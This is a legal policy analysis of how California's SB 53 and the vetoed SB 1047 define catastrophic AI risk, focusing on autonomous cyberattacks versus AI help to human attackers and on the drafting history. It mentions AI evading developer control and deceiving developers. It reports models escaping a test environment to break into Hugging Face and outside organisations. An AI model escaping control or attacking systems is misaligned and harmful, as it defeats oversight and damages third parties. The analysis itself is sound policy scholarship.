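# Autonomous AI attacks and AI help to human attackers in frontier AI laws

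## What the harm definitions in frontier AI laws do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is a 2025 law that requires the developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose how they deal with the risk of a catastrophe. The law lists the ways a model can cause one. The list includes giving someone expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, but not giving someone expert-level help with a cyberattack. It covers cyberattacks only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a phrase the law does not explain.

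SB 53 was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws, so its wording matters outside California.

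### Models, agents, cyberattacks and uplift

Training an AI model means adjusting its numerical parameters through a large number of calculations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those in later rounds of training. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

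An agent is a model connected to software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and left to work through a task of many steps. *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis that staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a September hearing, lists online shopping, software development and cyberattacks among the tasks on which agents have had some success in tests.

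A cyberattack, in ordinary usage, is a deliberate attempt to break into computer systems, steal or lock their data, or stop them from working. A person can pick the target, ask an AI model for malicious code or a way around a defence, and run the attack. An AI agent can also carry out the attack itself, finding the weakness, writing the code and breaking in without human supervision.

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the ability a person gains from using a model, compared with working without it. SB 53 does not use the word, but "expert-level assistance" is a form of uplift. The committee's example is a classroom exercise at MIT in which students using chatbots took less than an hour to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and get detailed protocols for making them. The exercise can show how much information chatbots provide, but not whether the students could use it to build a weapon.

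### Severity, causation and route

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the term "catastrophic risk" for the harms its duties concern. To qualify, a risk must be "foreseeable and material" and meet conditions on severity (how bad the outcome is), causation (how the developer's model contributed to it) and route (what the model did).

To meet the law's severity threshold, "a single incident" must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. Property includes intangible property, which may matter for cyberattacks, since much of what they destroy or steal exists only as data. A fall in the value of a company's equity does not count. The law does not define a single incident, so it is unclear whether a campaign of twenty break-ins that cost $100 million each would meet the threshold.

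Under California's law, the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the main cause, and other people's decisions may come between the model and the victims. The Future of Privacy Forum compared this test with the one in New York's frontier AI bill, which was then awaiting signature and required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. California's test is looser. However, the Legislature excluded harm from information that anyone could find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model itself did not materially contribute.

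The route is a list of things that a frontier model might do:

- "Providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon.
- Engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.
- "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user."

A forum post, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, shortens these to "CBRN uplift, autonomous crime, or loss of control".

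If a small group without technical training uses a frontier model to make a nerve agent and kills 60 people, the model's expert-level assistance puts the case inside the definition. If the same group has the model write malicious software and uses it to shut down a hospital network, and 60 patients die, the case falls outside because the group chose the target and ran the attack, even though the model may have contributed just as much. The case would fall inside again if an agent had done all of this unsupervised. The definition separates these cases by the route to the harm, not by severity or causation.

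Much therefore depends on the word "cyberattack", which SB 53 does not define, although the chapter opens by defining twelve other terms, including "deploy", "model weight" and "property". A court can look to criminal law for the meaning of murder or extortion, but it would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "cyberattack". That leaves it unclear whether an agent that quietly copies files without damaging anything has carried out a cyberattack, though the law covers the copying anyway if it amounts to theft. There is also no obvious occasion to add a definition, because the annual review that the Legislature ordered from the state's Department of Technology covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

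The committee explained the routes in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and public information already allow. In its view, each route involves something that used to require expert knowledge. A search engine might point a person to the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can guide that person through making one. The committee also wrote that a large cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist, but a model can now write the malicious code and autonomously find exploitable weaknesses.

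Half of that argument concerns AI help to human attackers. Code that a model writes for a human attacker spares the attacker the same expertise, and the committee gave no reason why only autonomous attacks belong on the list. The Legislature's findings at the head of SB 53 are also broader. They include "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" beside biological attacks in a sentence about malicious uses and malfunctions, but they impose no duties.

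### What depends on the definition

Once a risk counts as catastrophic, it enters six sets of rules.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Where catastrophic risk comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Published frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The company describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk |
| Transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers | Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments |
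| Confidential summaries on internal use | Large frontier developers | They cover catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule |
| Incident reports within 15 days | All frontier developers | Two of the four kinds of reportable incident refer to catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | Employees may report dangers that result from catastrophic risk |
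| Ban on misleading statements | All frontier developers | It covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it |

The law centres on a framework in which a large developer sets out the capability thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses a threshold, and its use of outside assessors. The developer must follow the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. The law does not prescribe the thresholds or the safeguards.

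Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tampering with a model's weights and loss of control over a model are also reportable if they cause death or bodily injury, whether or not they meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

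Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three outside organisations. However autonomous the models were, a break-in of this kind counts as a materialised catastrophic risk only if it does more than $1 billion in damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This duty would apply regardless of the size of the damage.

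SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The Legislature repeated the definition of catastrophic risk in this chapter with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model", so the danger may come from a smaller model. Because the definition's routes to harm are the same, an employee who warned only that human hackers were getting expert help from the company's model would need some other ground, such as California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in place.

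The ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A commenter on the forum post objected that the ban still gives companies a reason to say as little as possible about catastrophic risk. The reply was that large developers cannot stay silent because the law requires them to publish frameworks and assessments. That answers the objection for formal documents but not for interviews and blog posts, which were the commenter's examples. The duty to publish and the ban on misleading the public use the same harm definition, so neither clearly covers a company's claims about how useful its model is to human hackers.

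A large frontier developer that fails to publish or report, makes a forbidden statement or doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Private parties cannot sue over noncompliance, as National Law Review points out, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, even though they have several of the same duties.

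### What does not depend on it

SB 53 does not ban the release of any model. A developer may conclude that its model poses a catastrophic risk, publish a summary of that conclusion and still release the model, provided that its own framework allows this. The law also creates no liability for the attack itself, so it gives victims of an AI-enabled cyberattack no claim against the developer, whether or not a human directed the attack. Victims keep any claims they have under other laws, because the Legislature made the new duties "cumulative" with existing ones.

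Ziosi and colleagues describe the purpose of SB 53 as easing an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed. Their remedy is to have companies disclose evidence that government bodies can check. On that account, the law's definition of catastrophic risk determines which evidence the state collects. The definition leaves out human-directed cyberattacks. These attacks are still illegal, but a developer can comply with SB 53 without assessing, publishing or reporting how much its model helps the people who carry them out.

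The definition would have had more legal effect under a bill that California nearly adopted a year earlier. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, which the bill did not quantify, or at least $500 million in damage, half the figure in SB 53. It included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure for which a model had given "precise instructions", so the ban on release would have covered help to human attackers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. For a repeat violation, it could have reached 30 percent.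 The Attorney General could also have sought damages.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by cost and scale and ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He argued that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved as dangerous. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The message contains no objection to the list of critical harms or to the language about precise instructions, so it does not explain the narrower treatment of cyberattacks that followed.

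After the veto, Newsom commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its final report, in June 2025, covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and urged lawmakers to focus on marginal risk. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on some of these recommendations. Drafts from that summer still included help with a cyberattack in the bill's definition of harm, but amendments in September 2025 removed it. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

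## How California's wording on cyberattacks changed from 2024 to 2025

The September 2025 amendment was the last of several changes to how California's frontier AI bills treated cyberattacks. In June 2024, SB 1047 had a broad test that covered human hackers helped by a model, and lawmakers narrowed it that summer. In July 2025, they gave SB 53 wording that was in some ways broader than that of the vetoed SB 1047, and they kept it until about three weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

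Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded most of these changes in bill analyses. *SB 1047* (2024), their analysis for a hearing on June 18, 2024, contains the June 5 text and the committee's proposed changes. They did the same for SB 53 for a hearing on July 16, 2025, and their September analysis covers the version that became law. The August 2024 wording comes from the bill the California Legislature sent to Newsom.

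| Version | Cyberattacks | Other crimes by a model | Help to a human attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 5, 2024 | At least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure that a model could "be used to enable" | The model acts "autonomously" | Covered if the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model |
| SB 1047, changes proposed for June 18, 2024 | Mass casualties or the same damage, "caused or enabled" by a model | The model acts "autonomously" | Covered |
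| SB 1047, passed August 28–29, 2024 | The same losses, from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," an attack on critical infrastructure | "Limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Covered if the instructions are precise |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | A model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" | "Limited human intervention" | Covered |
| SB 53, September 5, 2025, and as enacted | A cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | The same condition as for cyberattacks | Not covered |

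### SB 1047 in the summer of 2024

The June 5 version of SB 1047 depended on whether a model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that people could use it to cause one of the listed harms "in a way that would be significantly more difficult" without it. The list included at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. The clause did not specify who had to carry out the attack, so it covered both a gang that chose its own target and used the model for help and an agent that attacked on its own.

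This test came close to a definition of uplift. A developer would have compared what attackers could do with the model to what they could do with everything else available to them. Malicious software from the model would not have counted if a criminal could buy equally good software online, but the model's help would have counted if it let an amateur do work that had previously needed a specialist.

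Within two weeks the committee proposed removing the test, partly for clarity. The bill alternated between "hazardous capabilities" and "critical harms", and defined the second by pointing to the first, so the amendments put everything in terms of harms that a model "caused or enabled". Staff also thought the test excused too much. In their example, an autonomous robot goes on a stabbing spree, and its maker could argue that a person with a knife could have done the same harm just as easily. Senator Wiener and the bill's sponsors explained that they had only meant to exempt information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the amendments exempted harm from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible".

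The robot example is a good objection to using the comparison for a machine that acts by itself. It is weaker when a model gives advice or code to a person, because there the comparison with other sources shows whether the model made a difference. The committee dropped the comparison in both cases and kept only a question about where else the information exists. That question is easier to answer, but it does not measure how much the model's help added. A model that assembles scattered public facts into a working plan of attack may add a great deal without revealing anything new.

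Staff called the new exemption "imperfect", partly because information found online might have come from another advanced AI model. Wiener agreed to keep working on it. The final bill exempted only information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than a covered model, SB 1047's term for the large models it regulated.

By the time the Assembly and the Senate passed the bill, on August 28 and 29, lawmakers had also narrowed the clause on cyberattacks. It had covered every attack that a model enabled, but now the losses had to result from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," an attack or series of attacks on critical infrastructure. The clause would probably not have covered a model that only suggested a promising target, although it is uncertain how a court would have applied "precise instructions".

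The cyberattack clause had no condition on human involvement throughout that summer. A separate clause on crimes did, and that condition became looser. In June a model had to act "autonomously", but the final bill required only that it act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The final crimes clause also included conduct that would amount to "aiding and abetting" a crime if a human did it. It might have covered a model that helped a thief with little human supervision, so it was a possible second way for SB 1047 to cover help to criminals.

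### SB 53 in July 2025

When Wiener amended SB 53 on July 8, 2025, he went back to a test based on capabilities. A catastrophic risk now required harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability". A dangerous capability was a foundation model's capacity to do any of four things, one of which was to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". A foundation model could be a general-purpose model of any size. The other three capabilities were close to the routes in the enacted law, but the one on crimes had a looser condition of "limited human intervention".

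This clause was wider than the one in the bill that Newsom had vetoed. It covered attacks on any target, not only critical infrastructure, and any kind of assistance, not only precise instructions. Unlike the CBRN clause, it did not require the help to be "expert-level". The main limit was that the harm had to be death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A broad definition also burdened developers less than it would have in 2024, because SB 53 did not ban any release.

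For the July 16 hearing, the committee drafted its own amendments, and Wiener agreed to them. The amendments lowered the victim threshold from 100 to 50 and added murder and assault to the listed crimes, but did not change the phrase "conduct or assist in a cyberattack."

In the July 8 text, a dangerous capability mattered only as part of a catastrophic risk. The committee's amendments would also have required developers to publish the thresholds they used to decide whether a model had attained a dangerous capability, the actions they would take at each threshold, and any assessments of dangerous capabilities that arose from their internal use of models. A company would therefore have had to state at what point it considered its model dangerously good at helping hackers, even if it did not expect 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

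### What the September text changed

The September 5 text put cyberattacks and crimes into one clause, which covered either only if it took place with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The enacted law has the same wording.

Suppose extortionists write malicious software with a frontier model and use the software to black out a regional power grid, causing $2 billion in losses. Under the text of June 5, 2024, the attack would have counted if it had been significantly harder without the model. Under the bill that Newsom vetoed, it would have counted if the software amounted to precise instructions. Under the July 2025 text, it would have counted as assistance. Under the enacted law, it does not count, because people directed the attack.

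Deleting "assist" would have been enough to remove that case. The new condition on human involvement also narrows which attacks by the model itself are covered. The July text put no condition on attacks that the model conducted, so it covered a model that did all the technical work while a person approved every step. The new condition excludes such closely supervised attacks.

The condition is also stricter than the one the July text applied to crimes. An agent that a person checks now and then might well have been acting with "limited human intervention", but whether it is acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" depends on what "meaningful" requires. The July phrase mentioned only intervention, so the clause would still have covered an agent's crimes if a person watched it without stepping in. Under the September text, that person's oversight might be enough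 to exclude them.

The definition also changed from covering a model's capacity to covering its actions. In July, the harm had to involve a "capacity". Since September, it has to arise from an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things. This makes little difference for CBRN weapons, because giving expert-level assistance is something a model does. For cyberattacks, however, the model now has to carry out the attack.

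Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" affects campaigns of many smaller attacks. Under the July text, losses from related break-ins could have counted together. SB 1047 also had wording for such campaigns, first "multiple related incidents" and later a "series of cyberattacks". The enacted law refers only to "a single incident". A court that looked at the drafting history could infer from the deletion that lawmakers did not want to add up losses from separate attacks, though it could still treat one piece of malicious software that spreads to many victims as a single incident.

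The September text also restored an exclusion for publicly available information. Even if "assist" had stayed, that exclusion would have taken much ordinary help to hackers out of the definition. For example, a model repeating a published guide to writing malicious software would not have counted as a catastrophic risk. Deleting "assist" also removed help that an attacker could not have found elsewhere, the kind that matters most if the law is about marginal risk.

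### The report on crossing a threshold

The committee's July amendments would also have created a new kind of reportable incident. A developer would have had to tell the Attorney General within 15 days when a model reached, "for the first time", one of the developer's own thresholds for a dangerous capability or a catastrophic risk, even if no one had been harmed.

Committee staff quoted two company documents that the governor's working group had cited to explain why thresholds were useful. Google had written that later versions of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model might reach a "critical capability level". At that level, a model "can be used to significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and cuts their cost by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

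Both thresholds concern uplift. Under the committee's version, a company with a threshold like Google's in its published protocol would have had to notify the state when a model first reached it. Under the enacted law, a model that reaches a threshold like OpenAI's can still pose a catastrophic risk if it gives expert-level help and the possible harm is severe enough. Making attacks ten times cheaper for human hackers is not a catastrophic risk under the law, though a model that does so could still pose one in another way, such as by attacking unsupervised.

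The threshold report would have given the state a warning before an attack, although each developer would have chosen its own thresholds and could have set them high to avoid reporting. SB 1047 would similarly have required developers to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", with a 72-hour deadline in the June 2024 version.

The September text has no threshold report. In their list of changes, committee staff wrote that lawmakers had limited certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm", but they did not mention the threshold report by name. Lawmakers also narrowed two other categories. The July text would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control over a model that caused property damage, whatever the amount. Developers must now report these only if they cause death or bodily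 injury.

That change matters for cyberattacks because they usually cost money and seldom injure anyone. Under the July text, a developer would have had to report it if its agent escaped control and wiped a company's files. Under the enacted law, the developer has to report this only if it also qualifies as one of the other kinds of incident.

### Who asked for the change

In the committee's September analysis, staff wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and listed thirteen ways this had been done. One was "narrowing and refining various definitions", and the only example given was the merging of dangerous capabilities into catastrophic risk. The list does not mention cyberattacks. To learn that the cyberattack wording had changed, a legislator would have had to compare the new definition, a page later, with the one from July.

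Lawmakers could have merged the two terms without dropping help to human attackers, so leaving it out in 2025 was a separate decision. They had made a similar merger in June 2024, when they replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm", and SB 1047 still covered such help because the new definition included harms that a model had "enabled".

Committee staff justified the list of routes with nearly the same paragraph in July and September, the one about attacks that once took a skilled computer scientist, even though the bill's wording had changed. In July, the paragraph's point about models writing malicious code matched the bill, since a model that writes code for a hacker assists in a cyberattack. Staff kept the paragraph after "assist" was removed from the bill, which probably explains why it only partly fits the enacted law. Both analyses also list cyberattacks under malicious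 uses and describe AI as lowering "technical barriers for attackers", including attackers who work for states.

The request closest to the eventual change came from the California Chamber of Commerce and a group of technology trade associations, which opposed the July text unless lawmakers amended it. In a letter that committee staff reprinted, this coalition objected to the phrase "assist in a cyberattack". It said existing software could already do this, and could already commit crimes with "limited human intervention". People already use computers and the internet to disrupt critical infrastructure with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, and the coalition argued that AI models of all sizes carried the same risk. It asked lawmakers to follow the working group's advice and focus on marginal risk.

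The committee had cited the same advice in support of the list. The two sides therefore agreed on the principle but disagreed about whether a frontier model gives attackers much that they could not already get. Neither offered a measurement. The coalition's argument is strong against the word "assist" as it stood, because a model can assist in an attack by doing something trivial. It is a weaker case for leaving out all assistance, because the exclusion for public information, or a qualifier like "expert-level" in the CBRN clause, would have dealt with the trivial cases.

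Much of what the coalition asked for appears in the September text.

| The coalition's position in July | The September text |
|---|---|
| Existing software can already "assist in a cyberattack" | Drops "assist" |
| The same is true of crime with "limited human intervention" | Requires "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| The bill has three overlapping terms for risk | Drops "dangerous capability" as a separate term |
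| "Single incident" contradicts "scheme, or course of conduct" | Keeps only the single incident |
| The definition should leave out public data and nonmaterial contributions | Excludes information available elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute |
| The definition should leave out "cyber threats", blackmail and theft by deception | Keeps cyberattacks, extortion and theft, but only when unsupervised |

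This match and the staff's remark about opposition concerns make it likely that the coalition's objections influenced the result, but they do not prove that the objections caused it. Both exclusions in the fifth row had close equivalents in SB 1047, so Wiener could have taken them from his own earlier bill. The coalition had also asked for cyber threats to be removed altogether, but lawmakers kept the autonomous ones.

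The chamber's position was consistent with its view of SB 1047. In a 2024 dispute over whether developers must be able to shut down their models, it argued that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm". A definition that leaves out attacks directed by humans follows the same reasoning, although SB 53 creates no liability for the attack itself.

Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, complained in July that companies might face investigation over "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". The September move from capacities to conduct fits that complaint. But the group's letter also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was not in the July 8 text, so the group may have been writing partly about a different draft.

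The reactions in September add little information about the change. The coalition thanked Wiener for recent improvements and then raised other objections, such as the focus on large companies, the protection of trade secrets and the size of the penalties. Staff reprinted only part of its letter, and that part did not mention cyberattacks. Anthropic's letter of support did not discuss the definition of a cyberattack either. The bill's supporters had written in July that AI-enabled hacking was among the risks SB 53 aimed to address, but the September analysis does not record what they thought of the narrower clause. Staff noted that the amendments had gone into print only late the week before and that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

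The coalition's letter does not contain the phrase lawmakers chose. Its three nouns, "oversight, intervention, or supervision", also appear in SB 1047's crimes clause, but with "limited" instead of "no meaningful". Similar wording in New York's frontier AI bill may have been a model. Staff did not identify in either analysis who proposed extending this condition to cyberattacks. Neither SB 1047 nor the July text had applied it to them.

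## Help to human attackers: "precise instructions", "expert-level assistance" and "assist"

California lawmakers have used three phrases for the help a model gives to someone who wants to cause a disaster. SB 1047 covered a model "providing precise instructions for conducting" a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered a model that could "assist in a cyberattack". SB 53 as enacted covers "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon.

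Each phrase is an attempt to express uplift in legal terms. None of the texts defines its phrase, so what each one covers depends on its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and the comments of legislative staff. Two of the three never became law, so no court will settle what they meant.

### What the model has to supply

"Precise instructions" is the narrowest of the three phrases. Instructions tell a person what to do, so the phrase excludes an account of how past attacks worked or an opinion about which company has weak defences, though an attacker could use either. The instructions also have to be for an attack on critical infrastructure, so exact directions for robbing a chain of shops would not have counted. It is less clear whether the model's answer has to mention such a target. For example, a person could ask how to disable a certain make of industrial controller without saying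 that a water company uses it.

"Precise" describes how exact the instructions are, not how much skill they contain. A simple step-by-step recipe is precise, but a specialist's hint that saves an attacker months of work may not be. The phrase "precise instructions" can also cover information the attacker already had.

"Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help, not its form, which can be advice, calculations, code or an explanation of why an experiment failed. SB 53 gives no test for whether help is expert-level. The phrase could mean help as good as an expert would give, even if only another specialist could use it, or help that lets an untrained person perform like an expert, even if the steps are simple.

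The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave some support to the reading about untrained people with its example of a model that guides a user through making a pathogen, in place of an expert the user does not have. But committee staff used the example to explain why all four dangerous capabilities were on the July 2025 list, including help with cyberattacks, which did not have to be expert-level.

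SB 53 does not require the person to be a novice either. The clause still covers a trained chemist who gets expert-level help with a nerve agent. But the help must concern the weapon's creation or release, so advice on avoiding the police afterwards would not count.

"Assist in" sets no requirement for the form or quality of the help. If an attack begins with a fraudulent email, a model that corrects the email's spelling has assisted in the attack. Almost any general-purpose model can do this, so the phrase barely distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones.

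The order from strict to loose is only rough, because "precise" and "expert-level" measure different things. The Legislature also attached them to different dangers. SB 1047 set no condition on the kind of help a model gave with weapons. It counted the "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon that caused mass casualties if a covered model had caused or materially enabled it. SB 53 added a condition on the quality of the help given with weapons.

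### Five kinds of help with an attack

Suppose a group wants to shut down a regional electricity network, and the attack does enough damage to pass every threshold. A model could help in several ways, from general teaching to doing part of the work. SB 53 does not apply "expert-level assistance" to cyberattacks, but the table includes the phrase because it is the obvious candidate if lawmakers wanted to cover them. The table shows only whether the help is of the right kind, not whether it made enough difference to the outcome.

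| What the model does | "Precise instructions" (SB 1047) | "Expert-level assistance" (if it applied to cyberattacks) | "Assist" (SB 53, July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a type of software flaw | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Finds a flaw that nobody knew about | Probably not | Usually | Yes |
| Writes a working tool | Uncertain | Depends on the tool | Yes |
| Plans an attack on the network | Yes, if the plan is exact | Depends on the plan | Yes |
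| Carries out one step | Only if the step is itself an attack | Depends on the step | Yes |

A model that explains a type of flaw, as a textbook would, describes how a common programming mistake lets strangers into a system but gives no directions for attacking anyone. A good student could give the same explanation, so it is hard to call it expert-level. It is still assistance if the group learns something from it and uses it. Programmers need the same explanation to avoid the mistake, so a law that uses the word "assist" has to rely on its other conditions to exclude ordinary teaching.

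Finding an unknown flaw may be the most valuable help of the five, because nobody has yet had a chance to repair it. It is also specialist work, so it fits "expert-level assistance" well, but it fits "precise instructions" badly because a report of a weakness in a program shows the group where to attack and leaves them to work out how. If the model adds a demonstration of how to trigger the flaw, the report comes closer to instructions. The network operator's own security staff would want the same report.

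SB 1047's phrase "precise instructions" is hardest to apply when a model writes a working tool, because a program consists of very precise instructions, but they are written for a computer. Two other parts of the bill suggest that lawmakers meant to include tools. The California Legislature listed "weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities" among the things that AI might help people create. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software, but only if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do harm, so lawmakers had considered models that make other software more dangerous.

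The rest of the phrase supports a narrower reading. Instructions "for conducting" an attack sound like directions to the person who will conduct it, and lawmakers could have added "code" or "tools" if they wanted to cover them. Under this reading, however, the definition would cover a model that explained step by step how to build and use the program, but not one that wrote the program for the group. The broad reading avoids this odd result and is probably the better one, though a developer would have had a serious argument against it.

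SB 53's word "assistance" does not have this problem, because writing a program for someone helps them. The program would still have to be expert-level. A simple script that overloads a website would not be, but a program that works against the control systems of an electricity network probably would be.

Planning is the clearest case of precise instructions, because the model's plan sets out which system the group should enter first, what to do there and what to do next. A vaguer plan, such as a suggestion to start with a supplier whose defences are weaker than the operator's, can be useful without being precise. If the group had wanted to shut down a supermarket chain instead, SB 1047's cyberattack clause might not have covered even the most exact plan, because a supermarket chain may not count as critical infrastructure.

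In the last case, the group tells an agent to break into one of the operator's computers. The agent succeeds and hands control to a member of the group, who does the rest. The agent has given the group access to a computer but no instructions. SB 1047 might still have covered this, because the break-in is arguably itself a cyberattack, and the same clause included a model "conducting" a cyberattack, whether or not a human supervised it.

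Other steps would have been harder to fit under SB 1047. An agent that searches the internet for the operator's exposed machines, or searches stolen files for passwords, does not instruct anyone, and neither task is clearly an attack by itself. The bill therefore covered a model that told people how to attack and a model that attacked, but it was unclear about a model that did some of the work for human attackers. The phrase "precise instructions" suits a chatbot that answers questions better than it suits an agent working alongside a human hacker.

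SB 1047 also covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of similar severity, and a court might have used this catch-all clause to close the gap. JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, a legal overview for developers, said the clause could be the most worrying part of the definition for companies. The clause required the harm to be severe enough but set no condition on what the model did. But a court could also have reasoned that lawmakers chose "precise instructions" to exclude vaguer help, and that covering such help through the catch-all would make that choice pointless. SB 53 has no catch-all clause.

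### Whether the attacker needed the help

Help can meet any of the three phrases even if the attacker could have managed without it. The bills separately require that the help made a real difference. SB 1047 counted only harms that a model had "caused or materially enabled". In both the July draft and the enacted text of SB 53, the developer's activities must "materially contribute" to the harm.

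Enabling something means making it possible, while contributing only means adding to it, so "materially enable" sounds like the stricter test. The blogger Zvi, who supported the bill, took a similar view in *Guide to SB 1047*. He thought the word "materially" made clear that a small contribution was not enough, and that the help had to be "robust and counterfactually important to the outcome".

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described a stricter test. It predicted that judges would often look at whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning the harm would not have happened without it. If the attacker could have done the same damage anyway, the developer would not have been responsible under the bill.

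These tests can give different answers. Suppose a gang could have carried out an attack by hiring programmers for six months, but a model let it do so in two weeks. Under the but-for test, the model probably does not count, because the gang could have attacked without it. Under Zvi's reading, the answer depends on whether the speed was important to the outcome. Under SB 53's "materially contribute", the model would probably count, because it did much of the work that led to the harm.

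How much "materially enable" and "materially contribute" matter depends on the phrase they go with. "Materially enable" would exclude precise instructions that the person already knew. For weapons, "materially contribute" excludes fewer cases, because expert-level help that someone used to build a weapon will usually have contributed a good deal. With "assist", "materially contribute" is the main limit, since correcting the spelling in an email is assistance but hardly a material contribution to a billion-dollar loss.

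This partly answers the trade associations that opposed the July draft because existing software can already "assist in a cyberattack". Trivial assistance would not have counted as a catastrophic risk. However, the committee's amendments would also have required developers to publish thresholds for the dangerous capability itself, without the material contribution condition. Nearly every chatbot can assist in a cyberattack if the phrase is read literally, so each developer would have had to choose its own stricter meaning to set a useful threshold.

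Only SB 1047's early drafts made the comparison part of the definition. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Senator Wiener introduced it that February, did not contain the phrase "precise instructions". Its test, which lawmakers later dropped, was whether a listed harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The gang with six months of hired programmers would probably have met this test, because the attack only had to be much harder without the model. Instructions, code and finished work all counted if they made enough difference.

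The comparison was with a world without "a covered model", which seems to mean without any covered model. On that reading, a company could not have defended itself by pointing to a competitor's equally capable covered model, because the comparison excluded that model too. Under a but-for test it might have been able to, since an attacker who could not use one model could have used the other. The comparison still included smaller AI models, search engines and hired experts, which the attacker could have used anyway.

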